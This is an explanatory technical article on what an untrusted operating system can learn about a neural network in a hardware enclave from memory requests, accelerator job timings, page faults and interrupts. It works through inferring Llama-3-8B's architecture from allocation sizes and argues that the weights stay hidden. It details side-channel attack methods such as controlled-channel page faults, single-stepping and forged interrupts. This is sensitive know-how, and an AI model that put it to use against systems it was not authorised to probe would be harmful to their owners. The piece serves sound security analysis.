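# What memory requests and job timings reveal about a neural network in a trusted enclave, and whether they can expose its weights

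## What an enclave hides and what the operating system still manages

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the operating system cannot read the memory inside it. Companies use enclaves to run neural networks on machines they do not own. The operating system still allocates memory and processor time, and it can record how much memory the network requests and how long each piece of its work takes. Since at least 2015, security researchers have studied what an attacker can do with such records.

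Typically, a company has spent a great deal on training a language model and wants to run it on customers' phones or a rented server, which someone else administers. A phone's owner can break the manufacturer's restrictions and take over the operating system. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this threat. A cloud provider controls the operating system from the start. Encrypting the model file protects it only on disk, because the processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model, and whoever controls the operating system can ordinarily copy them out of memory.

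### Weights, architecture and the parts of a transformer

A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Here they include biases, which the network adds rather than multiplies. The network's architecture is the type, number and size of its layers and how they connect.

A layer that turns three numbers into two has a matrix of two rows and three columns, plus one bias for each row. For example, the rows might be (0.5, −1, 2) and (1, 0, −0.25), the biases −3 and −2, and the input (2, 1, 4). The first row gives 1 − 1 + 8 = 8, which becomes 5 after adding the bias. The second gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, which becomes −1. The layer then applies an activation function to each result. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the layer's output is (5, 0).

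The architecture of this layer is "two by three, with biases, then ReLU", and its weights are the eight numbers. At two bytes each, they occupy 16 bytes, and the computation before ReLU takes six multiplications and six additions. Any other eight numbers would take the same space and the same number of operations. This is the intuition behind the claim that memory requests and job timings cannot expose weights, and it holds as long as the program treats all values alike. If the program skipped the multiplication by 0, or ran different code for the negative result than for the positive one, its behavior would depend on the weights.

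Most language models are transformers, which consist largely of a tall stack of such matrix layers, but far bigger ones. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary matrix holds one row of numbers for each token, and that row becomes the vector that passes up through the stack. Each level first applies attention matrices to the vector, usually four of them. Three produce a query, a key and a value for each token. The model compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and mixes their values accordingly, and the fourth matrix feeds the mixture back into the vector. Two or three feed-forward matrices then widen the vector and shrink it again. At the top, a vocabulary matrix, in some models the same one as at the bottom, turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

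These matrices differ widely in size. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, a feed-forward part that expands them to four times that length, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a square attention matrix has about 17 million weights, a feed-forward matrix about 67 million, and the vocabulary matrix about 410 million.

A transformer also works in two phases. In prompt processing, or prefill, it takes in all the tokens of the user's text together, so each matrix multiplies a batch of vectors. In generation, or decoding, it produces one token at a time, so each matrix multiplies a single vector per token. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step, and this cache grows with the text. With 32 levels and two bytes per number, the cache of the model just described would grow by half a megabyte per token (2 × 4,096 × 32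 × 2 bytes). Many recent models use less space because they share keys and values between parts of the attention computation.

### What the host keeps

*They don't care about this* (2026), a study of how enclave software is put together, uses "enclave" for both protected processes and protected virtual machines. In the trust model it describes, the software's owner trusts the processor, its firmware and the enclave's own code, but treats the host as a possible attacker. "Host" here means both the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer. Many enclaves support remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a measurement of the loaded code so that a company can check what is running before it releases the key to its model.

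The operating system still manages the machine's resources, even though it is a suspected attacker. *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) gives a practical reason for this, which is that the system can then run many programs side by side, move memory to disk and support existing software with few changes. Moving all resource management into the enclave would also increase the amount of code that the owner has to trust. How much of it the operating system keeps depends on the type of enclave.

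Arm TrustZone, which is common in phones, splits the chip into a normal world and a secure world. The normal world runs the full operating system and ordinary apps. The secure world runs a small operating system and a few trusted programs, and only it can access memory that the hardware marks as secure. OP-TEE is one such small operating system, and the *Core* chapter of its documentation explains that it has no scheduler of its own. The Linux kernel in the normal world decides when a trusted thread runs, an interrupt meant for the normal world suspends the thread, and trusted programs must request files through the normal world. How much memory use reveals to the normal world depends on the system's design. Many systems reserve a fixed secure region when the device starts, which reveals little about any one model, but a system that requests memory from the normal world while it runs, as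 TZ-LLM does, exposes those requests.

Intel SGX isolates part of a single process. Intel has dropped it from its client processors, but *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) notes that its server processors still widely support it. Under SGX, the host keeps the page tables, which map the addresses a program uses to physical memory in 4,096-byte blocks called pages. The hardware checks that the host does not substitute one page for another. The host can still mark a page as absent, or read the flags that the processor sets when a program touches or changes a page, as *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) explains. The host can also interrupt the enclave. The processor then saves the enclave's registers in protected memory and hands control to the host, and the enclave stays paused until the host resumes it. An SGX enclave also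 has to involve the host whenever a program's memory expands or shrinks, according to *Adaptive and Efficient Dynamic Memory Management for Hardware Enclaves* (2025).

A confidential virtual machine, such as one built with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, puts a whole operating system inside the protected area along with the program. This guest system allocates memory from a pool supplied by the host, so a request for one matrix need not reach the host. However, users must trust more code because the protected area includes the operating system. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of language models running in both SGX and TDX, contrasts TDX's full guest operating system with the minimal library operating system that is enough for SGX.

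According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), the host of a confidential virtual machine still controls physical memory pages, processor time and devices, among other things, and can interrupt the machine at any point. The machine exchanges data with devices through shared memory that TDX does not protect, so the tenant has to encrypt that data. AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP (2020) likewise leaves disk encryption to the virtual machine. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* that the host can always withhold resources, so neither vendor promises that the machine will run.

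Neural networks also use an accelerator, either a graphics processor (GPU) or, on phones, a neural processing unit (NPU), a block of the chip that runs matrix operations. According to Wang and Oswald's survey, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), the GPU driver allocates the accelerator's memory and schedules its tasks, and its location varies between systems. StrongBox, a research design for Arm chips, leaves the driver in the normal world, while Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, relies on a driver inside a confidential virtual machine. If the host schedules the accelerator's jobs, it can time each one directly. If the driver runs inside the enclave, the host no longer handles the scheduling or memory allocation.

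### Side channels, from coarse to fine

A side channel is an observable by-product of a computation, such as its duration, that carries information about secret data. It can exist even when the isolation works as designed, because the host reads nothing from protected memory and only watches resources that it manages anyway. An ordinary security hole, by contrast, is a failure of the isolation. In their assessment of TDX, Swidowski and colleagues found one that let a hypervisor fully compromise a protected virtual machine, and Intel has since fixed it.

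The channels that matter for a neural network differ in how small a detail they expose.

| Channel | What the host can record | Smallest unit it can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | How much memory the enclave holds | The whole model, plus its working data |
| Size of each request | A list of allocations in order | One matrix, if the program requests matrices separately |
| Duration of each job | Start and end of every accelerator job | Typically one matrix multiplication |
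| Pages touched | The order in which the enclave reaches its pages | 4,096 bytes of code or data |
| Single instructions | The enclave's progress after each instruction | One machine instruction |

The order is rough because space measured in pages can't be compared directly with time measured in instructions. The upper three rows depend mostly on how a system's designers divide the work between enclave and host. The lower two depend on page tables and interrupts, which a host needs some technique to exploit.

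Xu and colleagues named the technique for pages the controlled channel. The host removes a page from the enclave's page tables. When the enclave next needs that page, the processor raises a fault, and the host records which page it was, restores it and lets the enclave continue. Suppose a program calls one routine for a positive number and another for a negative one, and the two routines lie on different pages. The sequence of faults then reveals the sign, without the host ever reading the number. Earlier side channels were often noisy, so attackers had to average over many runs. This one is free of noise because the host itself causes the faults. However, the hardware gives the host only the page number, not the position within the page. Once the processor has cached the page's address, further visits cause no new fault, so the faults don't show whether a short loop that stays on the same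 pages ran three times or thirty.

Single-stepping gets past that limit. The host sets a timer to interrupt the enclave after every instruction, so it can count the instructions between page accesses and work out how many times the loop ran. Constable and colleagues report that in the original evaluation of SGX-Step, an open-source tool for single-stepping, over 97 percent of interrupts advanced the enclave by exactly one instruction and the rest by none. *SEV-Step* (Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to AMD's virtual machines.

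A cache line, the 64-byte block that a processor moves in and out of its fast memory, is smaller than a page but larger than an instruction. *Leaky Cauldron on the Dark Land* (2017) showed that SGX enclaves can be monitored at this resolution, and *OTRO* (2026) describes a tracer that does so on a TDX machine whose memory stays encrypted. The host can observe less at the page level on TrustZone because the secure world's own operating system keeps its page tables, but the host's interrupts still suspend trusted threads.

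The manufacturers have been fairly open about these limits. Intel's developer reference for SGX, as quoted by Constable and colleagues, says the technology "is not designed to handle side channel attacks" and leaves protection to those who write the enclave's code. AMD's white paper takes a similar position on attacks that watch the processor's internal data structures. It also excludes fingerprinting, in which the host uses access patterns or performance counters to work out what software a virtual machine is running. AMD argues that the data in a virtual machine is usually more sensitive than the identity of the code. That is reasonable for a database but less so for a neural network, because the weights are data while the architecture is closer to the kind of fact that fingerprinting reveals, and a company may want to keep both secret.

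Whether a channel reveals the architecture is therefore a separate question from whether it reveals the weights. Revealing the architecture matters less when a model follows a published design, and Spielman and colleagues assume that their attacker knows the architecture or can recover it by other means. For the weights, the small layer above suggests a boundary between sizes and behaviour that depends on values, but where that boundary falls depends on the actual software and chip.

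An enclave could try to disguise its memory requests and job timings with dummy loading, in which it requests or loads memory that the model does not need, or dummy computation, in which it runs work and discards the result. Both use extra memory or time, and how much can vary greatly with the method. In *Preventing Your Faults from Telling Your Secrets*, Shinde, Chua and colleagues (2015) masked the page faults of cryptographic programs. A generic version of their defence slowed programs by a factor of up to 4,000. When developers helped optimise the code, the overhead fell to at most 29 percent, and a variant that requires hardware changes reduced it to about 7 percent.

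## What a protected language model on a phone shows the operating system

TZ-LLM runs a language model in the secure world of Arm TrustZone. Its designers disclose that the host, here the phone's normal operating system, can learn the sizes of the model's tensors (arrays of numbers, such as one layer's weight matrix) and the durations of its jobs on the neural processing unit (NPU). Both leaks come from leaving memory and the NPU under the host's management, not from programming errors. Wang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented the system in April 2026 at EuroSys, a computer systems conference. They built it from OpenHarmony, a phone operating system, and llama.cpp, a program for running language models, and tested it on a board with a Rockchip processor and 16 GB of memory.

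### Why the enclave cannot reserve its memory

A fixed reserve of secure memory would avoid these requests. For Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, the reserve would need to be about 8 GB, even at eight bits per weight. Phones have at most 24 GB of memory, according to Wang and colleagues, so permanently reserving 8 GB would leave ordinary apps short of memory even when nobody was using the model.

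TZ-LLM therefore takes memory from the host when a prompt arrives and gives it back later. This is slow because TrustZone can protect only eight regions of memory, and each must be one unbroken stretch. Free memory on a running phone is scattered, so Linux first has to move other programs' data out of the way. Wang and colleagues timed a simple version of the process with Llama-3-8B and a prompt of 512 tokens. Starting the software took 2.3 seconds, allocating memory took 4.4, reading the encrypted weights from flash storage took 4.1, and decrypting them took 0.9. The CPU then took 165 seconds to process the prompt. The NPU processes the prompt 12.5 times as fast as the CPU, but it generates the answer only 1.3 times as fast, when each matrix multiplies a single vector at a time.

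TZ-LLM shortens the wait by doing these steps in parallel. A transformer uses its weights in the same order for every prompt, so the enclave can fetch the next tensors while it computes with earlier ones. Across four models and three sets of realistic prompts, the first token appeared 76 to 91 percent sooner than in the simple version. It came 5 to 28 percent later than in an unprotected system that also loads its weights from flash, and generation was 1.3 to 4.9 percent slower.

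The fixed order also matters for secrecy, because the sequence of weight requests does not depend on the prompt. TZ-LLM loads even the weights that a prompt will not use. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, TZ-LLM loads all the sub-networks. Wang and colleagues describe this as a performance limitation, but it also prevents the memory requests from revealing which sub-networks the model chose.

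### Following the memory requests

During prompt processing, TZ-LLM prepares each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, by allocating memory for its weights, loading them and decrypting them. The enclave requests memory by calling a function with the region to extend and the number of bytes, as Wang and colleagues show in their listing of the interface. The secure world's operating system forwards the request to a driver in Linux, which supplies a block next to the previous one. Linux needs the size to fill each request, so it receives the tensor sizes in the order in which the model uses them. Rounding the sizes to whole pages hides almost nothing, since a matrix with 17 million one-byte weights fills about 4,000 pages.

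In practice, the list of memory requests may not have one entry per tensor. TZ-LLM splits long allocation and decryption tasks into smaller ones so that urgent computation can interrupt them. If each small task makes its own request, the host has to add up the sizes of several requests to get the size of one tensor.

Next, the host's file system reads the encrypted weights from flash straight into the new block, which the hardware does not protect yet. This avoids a second buffer and a copying step, and the host gets only encrypted data. But the host needs the file position and number of bytes for each read. Wang and colleagues do not list this as a leak, but it follows from their design. It would reveal the tensor sizes to the host a second time, perhaps more clearly, since they describe splitting only the allocation and decryption tasks. Any attempt to hide the sizes would therefore have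 to cover file reads as well as memory requests.

Once the data is in place, the secure world's operating system extends the protected region over the block, and the hardware then stops the host from reading it. The enclave decrypts the weights with a key that only the secure world can unlock, and it uses checksums to detect forged data. The host can't see the decrypted weights, but it can probably tell roughly how long decryption took, because it schedules the enclave's CPU threads.

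After the answer is complete, the enclave releases the weights in reverse order and wipes each block before Linux gets it back. It may keep the weights the model uses first so that the next prompt can start sooner, and then the host receives requests only for the rest. How much the enclave keeps depends on how much memory the host needs back. A hostile host could presumably reclaim all of it and record the whole sequence of requests again.

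While the model generates its answer, the weights stay in memory, so the host receives no new requests for them. It does receive requests for the key-value cache, which shares a separate memory region with the working buffers. The cache starts at a size set by the prompt, grows as the model generates tokens, and disappears when generation ends. In the timed run with Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues recorded 64 MB of cache for 512 tokens, or 128 KB per token. If the region grows in small steps, a host that knows this rate can work out the lengths of the prompt and the answer from that growth. This is also an inference from the design, and Wang and colleagues do not discuss it.

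Conversely, a host that knows the number of tokens can work out the memory used per token, which depends on the number of layers in the transformer and the width of their keys and values. The host will often know the token count, because an ordinary app passes the prompt to the enclave, and a compromised host can read what apps send or submit its own prompts. Token counts therefore reveal little about the user that the host could not read directly. But this access is worse for the model's owner than passive observation, because the host can try prompts of different lengths and see which sizes and times change.

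### Following an NPU job

Wang and colleagues estimate that the complete NPU driver for this chip, with the parts of Linux it depends on, has more than 60,000 lines, which is a lot of code to trust with the weights. Passing the NPU between two complete drivers also takes 32 milliseconds each time. They instead put about 1,000 lines in the secure world, enough to start a job and handle its completion. The host's driver still schedules all jobs and manages the NPU's power and frequency.

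For each job, the enclave prepares the NPU's commands and its input and output buffers in secure memory, where the host cannot read them. It then places an empty "shadow job" in the host's queue. The host can see from this that a secure job is waiting, but not what the job will compute.

When the shadow job's turn comes, the host's driver calls the small driver in the secure world. The secure driver checks that it has prepared this job and that the job has not yet run and is next in sequence. It then blocks the host from the NPU's control registers, redirects the NPU's interrupts to the secure world, waits for any ordinary job to finish, gives the NPU access to secure memory and starts the job. When the job ends, the secure driver hands the NPU back to the host and reports that the shadow job is complete, and the host schedules the next job.

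The host therefore knows when it handed the NPU over and when it got it back. That interval is slightly longer than the job because it includes the switching. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the total overhead of sharing the NPU accounted for 1.6 to 2.7 percent of the time to the first token and 2.3 to 5.7 percent of generation time. If the switching time varies little from job to job, the host could subtract it to estimate how long the job took.

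The NPU handles matrix multiplications, while attention and layer normalisation, which rescales the vector between matrices, run on the CPU. The host's queue is therefore close to a list of the model's matrix multiplications. The host can probably observe the CPU work too. Traditional TrustZone systems give each trusted program a single thread, but TZ-LLM allows several and pairs each one with a "shadow thread" in the normal world, which Linux schedules. The threads' register contents stay in the secure world, but Linux can time their turns on the processor. Attention takes longer as the text grows, so these times would also reveal something about the text's length.

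### How far the authors' claim reaches

Wang and colleagues exclude side channels from their threat model and discuss them in only one paragraph of their security analysis. They write that tensor sizes and job times "may reveal model structures, but not parameter values." They know of no public report of a side-channel attack that stole the weights of a language model on a device. They add that dummy loading and dummy computation could mitigate the leaks. They give no derivation for these claims and did not test them.

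The enclave requests memory for a tensor before it loads or decrypts the weights, so the tensor's size must come from the model's description and not from the weights.

The claim about job times assumes that the NPU takes equally long to multiply large numbers, small numbers and zeros. This may well be true of the Rockchip NPU, but the experiments measured its speed without testing whether it varied with the values.

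Wang and colleagues examine four interfaces through which a hostile host might tamper with the enclave: memory, NPU jobs, file loading and CPU threads. Their paragraph on side channels covers only memory and NPU jobs. File reads probably reveal nothing about the values of the weights, for the same reason that memory requests don't. CPU threads are a bigger gap, because a CPU can easily run different code depending on the numbers it processes. The claim that only the structure leaks therefore does not automatically extend to CPU threads, and Wang and colleagues do not argue that it does.

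The lack of public reports is weak evidence, because it concerns only the weights of on-device language models, and attackers have had few protected models of this kind to attack. Moon, Kim and colleagues observe in *ASGARD* (2025) that earlier TrustZone designs for protecting neural networks had not been adopted in practice. Many apps leave their models unprotected, so thieves have had easier targets.

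Dummy loading, one of the suggested defences, would compete with real weights for the flash storage and memory that TZ-LLM was designed to use sparingly. The paper does not estimate how much dummy loading a model would need.

### FlexServe keeps the sizes but may hide the jobs

*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, does not use unbroken regions of memory. A small trusted monitor controls a second layer of address translation and can withdraw any single page from the host, so Linux no longer has to move other programs' data to make room. Allocating 8 GB takes 0.57 seconds instead of 6.44. With its other improvements, including caching, FlexServe produces the first token 2.44 times as fast on average as a comparison system that uses unbroken regions but also has an NPU and parallel loading.

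Protecting individual pages makes little difference to the sizes that the host can record, because the enclave still requests a number of bytes and the monitor passes the request to Linux, which picks the pages. How much the enclave requests at once could matter more. FlexServe allocates, loads and decrypts one layer while it computes the previous one. If "layer" here means a whole transformer block and the enclave makes one request per block, each request would reveal the block's total size to the host but not the sizes of its individual matrices.

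FlexServe gives the host more to record in other ways. It can keep several models in memory, along with key-value caches from earlier prompts, and Linux can reclaim some of that memory when other apps need it. The enclave then chooses which pages to give up. It wipes pages that hold weights, but it encrypts pages that hold key-value caches and writes them to storage before giving them up. The host could therefore infer from a write that the pages probably held a cache, and roughly how large it was. FlexServe also learns the order in which an app tends to use models and loads the next one early, so the pattern of file reads might reveal what kind of task the app is doing.

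Wu and colleagues suggest that future versions could manage memory according to the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model. If this meant loading only the sub-networks a prompt needs, memory requests would depend on the data the model processes. TZ-LLM avoids this by loading the whole model.

FlexServe uses the host's NPU driver, but while the NPU works for the enclave, the monitor puts the driver's code and data in a sandbox that the host cannot access. Secure jobs therefore do not have to pass through a queue that the host can read. The host can still detect when it loses and regains the NPU, so what it learns depends on how often these switches happen. Switching before and after every job would give the host much the same list of durations as in TZ-LLM, while switching once for a whole prompt would give it only the total time. Each switch takes 0.21 milliseconds. FlexServe also divides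 matrices into blocks for the NPU, so one job does not necessarily correspond to one matrix.

Wu and colleagues do not present any of this as a defence. They exclude side channels from their threat model and do not discuss request sizes or job times in their security analysis.

### ASGARD hides the requests but not the interrupts

ASGARD, from Yonsei University in Seoul, runs the neural network in a protected virtual machine on an Android device. A small trusted part of the hypervisor isolates memory, and a larger untrusted part in the host manages it. In their tests, Moon and colleagues gave each virtual machine 512 MB, which the host set aside when the machine started. The virtual machine's own operating system then allocates memory to the network, so the host can see the total but not the sizes of the tensors.

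This is essentially the reservation that was impractical for TZ-LLM, but it works here because the networks are small. Of the four whose memory use Moon and colleagues report in detail, the largest needed about 55 MB. An 8 GB model would again leave other apps short of memory. The host may also be able to estimate the model's size from its encrypted file, which ASGARD keeps in ordinary storage.

The virtual machine controls the NPU directly, with an unmodified driver, so there is no queue of jobs in the host. However, the NPU's interrupts go to the host, which passes them on. The NPU raises an interrupt whenever it reaches an operation it does not support and the CPU has to take over. The processor must then leave the virtual machine, which takes time. Moon and colleagues counted these exits for six networks, first with the operations in their default order and then after regrouping them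 so that more of the CPU's work happened together.

| Network | Use | Exits in default order | Exits after regrouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | Image classification | 1 | 1 |
| InceptionV3 | Image classification | 10 | 10 |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | Object detection | 13 | 2 |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | Object detection | 18 | 10 |
| Lite Transformer encoder | Text understanding | 26 | 16 |
| Lite Transformer decoder | Text generation | 38 | 20 |

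In the default order, all six exit counts differ, so a host that knew it was dealing with one of these networks could identify it by counting exits alone. Regrouping was meant to save time, and it cut the decoder's slowdown from 34 percent to 3 percent. It also gives InceptionV3 and SSD-InceptionV2 the same count, although the host might still be able to distinguish them by the times between exits.

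In their security analysis, Moon and colleagues conclude, much as the TZ-LLM paper does, that the interrupts give insight into the architecture and the time between two of them may reveal which operations ran, but neither exposes the raw weights. To recover those, they write, an attacker would need a channel that depends on the values of the weights, such as floating-point operations whose duration varies with their inputs.

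They also point out that the host manages the NPU's clock, so it could slow the NPU down, which might make faint side channels easier to exploit. They leave this possibility to future work. It seems to apply to TZ-LLM as well, where the host's driver controls the NPU's frequency.

The host could also send a false interrupt, making the virtual machine continue with an incomplete result. If the host could force that result to be 1, for example, multiplying it by a weight would pass the raw weight to the next operation. Moon and colleagues think stealing a whole model this way would be difficult because of the many layers in between, and suggest the trusted part of the hypervisor could check that interrupts are genuine. TZ-LLM sends the interrupts of secure jobs directly to the secure world, so the host cannot fake a job's completion this way. The host still learns when each job ends because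 it has to schedule the next one.

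## What sizes and durations can encode, by calculation

The TZ-LLM paper says that tensor sizes and job times may reveal a model's structure but not its weights. Meta has published the architecture of Llama-3-8B, one of the models tested in the paper, so anyone can check what a host would infer from the sizes and times against it.

### From bytes to an architecture

Suppose the enclave requests memory for each tensor separately, and the host knows only that the model is a transformer. For Llama-3-8B with 8-bit weights, the host would record one very large request, then a sequence of nine requests that repeats 32 times, then a tiny request and another very large one. Two of the nine are also tiny. The other seven are for the matrices of one transformer layer, which come in only three sizes. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) lists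 these matrices for models of this type as four for attention and three for the feed-forward part.

| Matrix | Number | Bytes | 4 KB pages | Weights | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, attention output | 2 per level | 17,825,792 | 4,352 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| Key, value | 2 per level | 4,456,448 | 1,088 | 4,194,304 | 1,024 × 4,096 |
| Feed-forward | 3 per level | 62,390,272 | 15,232 | 58,720,256 | 14,336 × 4,096 |
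| Vocabulary | 2 in total | 558,170,112 | 136,272 | 525,336,576 | 128,256 × 4,096 |

The host records bytes, so it needs the storage format to work out the number of weights. TZ-LLM is based on the software llama.cpp. As Kurt explains in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), llama.cpp's 8-bit format divides a matrix into groups of 32 weights and stores a scaling factor with each group. Each group takes up 34 bytes, or 8.5 bits per weight, according to source code on docs.rs, a Rust documentation site.

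A host that does not know the format can find it by trying different numbers of bits per weight. In most transformers the query matrix is square, so its number of weights should be a perfect square. Here, 8.5 bits per weight gives a width of exactly 4,096, while two bytes would give 2,985.4, one byte 4,222.1 and 4.5 bits 5,629.4. Dividing the other matrices' weight counts by the width then gives 1,024 for the keys and values, 14,336 for the feed-forward part and 128,256 for the vocabulary.

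These numbers agree with Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), except that the paper gives the vocabulary size as 128,000. The memory requests give the exact figure, 128,256, which matches a copy of the model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

The calculated totals also match reported sizes. The matrices and the small normalisation vectors contain 8.03 billion weights in total. At 8.5 bits each, these weights take up 7.9 GB (with a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes), which is the size that Wang and colleagues report. At two bytes per matrix weight and four per normalisation weight, they take up 15,317.02 MiB, which is exactly the size that Kurt reports for the unreduced file of Llama-3.1-8B, a later model with the same matrix shapes.

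Every matrix in the table fills a whole number of 4 KB pages, but larger pages would slightly obscure the exact sizes. If the host handed out memory only in 2 MB pages, the square matrix would take nine, as would one of any width from 3,974 to 4,214. The only multiple of 128 in that range is 4,096, and designers almost always choose widths that are multiples of a power of two. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, round their estimates to multiples of 128 for this reason. The feed-forward width would have three candidates instead of one: 14,080, 14,208 and 14,336.

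### What the sizes leave open

The assumption that the query matrix is square needs support, because the sizes also fit a model with a width of 2,048 and a query matrix of 8,192 by 2,048. The other three divisions would still give whole numbers. The tiny requests can be used to distinguish the two models, because a normalisation vector has one number for each unit of width. At four bytes per number, it takes 16 KB for a width of 4,096 and 8 KB for a width of 2,048.

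The key-value cache gives a second check. It took 128 KB per token in Wang and colleagues' timed run. Dividing that by 32 layers, by two for keys and values, and by two bytes per number leaves 1,024 numbers, which matches the key width in the table. The narrower model would have needed 256 KB per token.

The sizes of the weight matrices don't reveal the number of attention heads. A transformer splits its queries, keys and values into heads, which compare tokens separately, but it stores the weights of all heads in the same matrices. Llama-3-8B has 32 query heads and 8 heads for keys and values, each with 128 numbers. A model with 64 query heads and 16 heads for keys and values, each with 64 numbers, would have matrices of the same size. Both head sizes are used in practice. The smallest model in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* has heads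 of 64 numbers.

Sizes also do not reveal the activation function or the constants the model uses to encode each token's position. Sizes alone are not enough to tell the key matrix from the value matrix, or the three feed-forward matrices from one another, but anyone who knows the software can usually do so from the order of the requests.

Mixed storage formats make it harder to infer a matrix's shape from its size. One file can use different formats for different tensors, according to *llama.cpp*, a guide from the developers of the Qwen models. Kurt's measurements of a popular 4-bit variant imply an average of 4.9 bits per weight. Its basic format takes only 4.5, according to C-Kernel-Engine's *Quantization Deep Dive*, so some tensors must use a larger one. Two feed-forward matrices of the same shape, one in each format, would take 33 MB and about 48 MB, and the host might think their shapes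 differ. The host could still test each size against the few known formats, as it did for the square matrix.

### What job times add

A simple formula predicts how long a matrix multiplication takes:

t ≈ max(operations / compute rate, bytes / bandwidth)

Each weight requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, and the chip also has to move the weights, inputs and results through memory. The computation takes as long as the slower of these two activities. *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* (2025) applies this formula to single matrix products. The formula assumes that arithmetic and data transfer overlap perfectly, as *EfficientRollout* (2026) points out.

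*Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) gives both rates for the Jetson Orin NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices: 70 trillion 8-bit operations and 102 GB per second. For Llama-3-8B at 8.5 bits per weight, the formula then gives these times:

| Matrix | Generating one token | Prompt of 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Query, attention output | 0.17 ms | 0.98 ms |
| Key, value | 0.04 ms | 0.25 ms |
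| Feed-forward | 0.61 ms | 3.44 ms |

During generation, reading the weights takes nearly all the time, and the arithmetic for a feed-forward matrix would take less than two microseconds. For the long prompt, arithmetic is the limit or close to it. The limit shifts from memory reads to arithmetic at roughly 400 tokens. In both columns, the times have about the same ratio as the sizes, 4 to 1 to 14, so the job times largely repeat what the host already learns from the memory requests.

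Job timings add information where the memory requests are incomplete. If an enclave made a single request of 231.7 MB for each level, the host could not determine from the request alone how that memory was divided among the seven matrices, but it could from job times in the ratio 4:1:1:4:14:14:14. Timings also show how often the model uses a matrix. Some designs save memory by running the same weights at several levels, in which case the host would see one request but several jobs. Generation time scales with the number of bytes and long-prompt time with the number of operations, so a host that knows the chip's rates for both could compare the two phases to estimate the bits per weight.

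Prompt length is the most obvious confounder. On long prompts, a matrix takes as long to process as a matrix half its size does on a prompt twice as long. A host that knows the number of tokens, as it often will, can correct for this, and a host that doesn't can still use the ratios between jobs. A host that can time only the whole prompt learns less, because networks of different shapes can take the same time. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) models prompt-processing time as proportional to the number of levels times the square of the width. By that formula, 32 levels of width 4,096 take as long as 128 levels of width 2,048.

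Ellis and colleagues had only such totals, because they timed models from outside, through the interface that customers use. They sent long prompts and fitted a straight line to the response times of models they knew. The slope combines the effects of software efficiency, memory bandwidth, number format and details of the architecture, and one family of models, Qwen 3.5, needed its own slope. Even when they supplied the correct width, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 50 percent on average for models with at least three billion weights. A host that schedules the jobs has a much easier task, because it can count 32 repetitions of the same seven jobs, and noise in the individual times does not change the count.

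To measure widths, though, the host needs accurate times. A job with a square matrix of width 4,096 would take 6 percent longer if the width were 4,224, the next multiple of 128. The two largest candidates for the feed-forward width differ by less than 1 percent. An answer of 100 tokens contains 6,400 jobs with a square matrix, and averaging their times shrinks the random error by a factor of 80.

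Systematic errors do not average out, and they can be large. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) compared calculated and measured generation times for Llama-3.1-8B with a text of 2,048 tokens. The calculated time, which assumes the weights and cache are read at full bandwidth, was 78 percent of the measured time on Nvidia's L4 data-centre GPU but only 30 percent on the much faster H100. Part of the gap comes from the processor starting each GPU operation separately. When Chen recorded the whole sequence of operations and replayed it, a similar model ran 26 percent faster on the H100 and 3 percent faster on the L4.

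Software matters just as much. Chen ran the same seven-billion-weight model in two 4-bit versions on the same L4, and one took 45 milliseconds per token and the other 17. Kurt found similar irregularities in prompt processing on a server CPU, where one 4-bit format reached 97 tokens per second, another 55, and the unreduced model 80. An attacker therefore can't just put a chip's advertised rates into the formula. But a phone's owner can remove much of this difficulty by running known models on the same NPU and using their times as a reference.

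### Why the weights would not show

Everything the host records, sizes and times in order, forms a trace. The argument that a trace reveals structure but not weights is strongest as a statement about probability. The trace may depend on the architecture (including the storage format), on the number of tokens in the prompt and answer, and on the state of the machine, such as its clock speed and what other programs are doing. If it depends on nothing else, then

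P(trace | architecture, lengths, machine state, weights) = P(trace | architecture, lengths, machine state)

Once the first three are fixed, the trace carries no information about the weights. Any other weights, even random numbers, would give the host the same traces with the same probabilities, so more observations or a cleverer analysis would not help. This is a stronger guarantee than most encryption offers, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could in theory break most ciphers.

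The condition has to include the answer's length as well as the prompt's, because the weights determine when a model stops writing. If Llama-3-8B answers a question in 40 tokens and a retrained version takes 60, the host can tell them apart by counting jobs. The count does not help an attacker who can already read the answer.

The equation rests on three premises:

- The computation is dense, meaning that the model carries out every multiplication for every token, whatever the numbers are.
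- Storage has a fixed size, so a matrix of a given shape and format takes the same number of bytes whatever its values.
- The hardware works at the same speed for all values.

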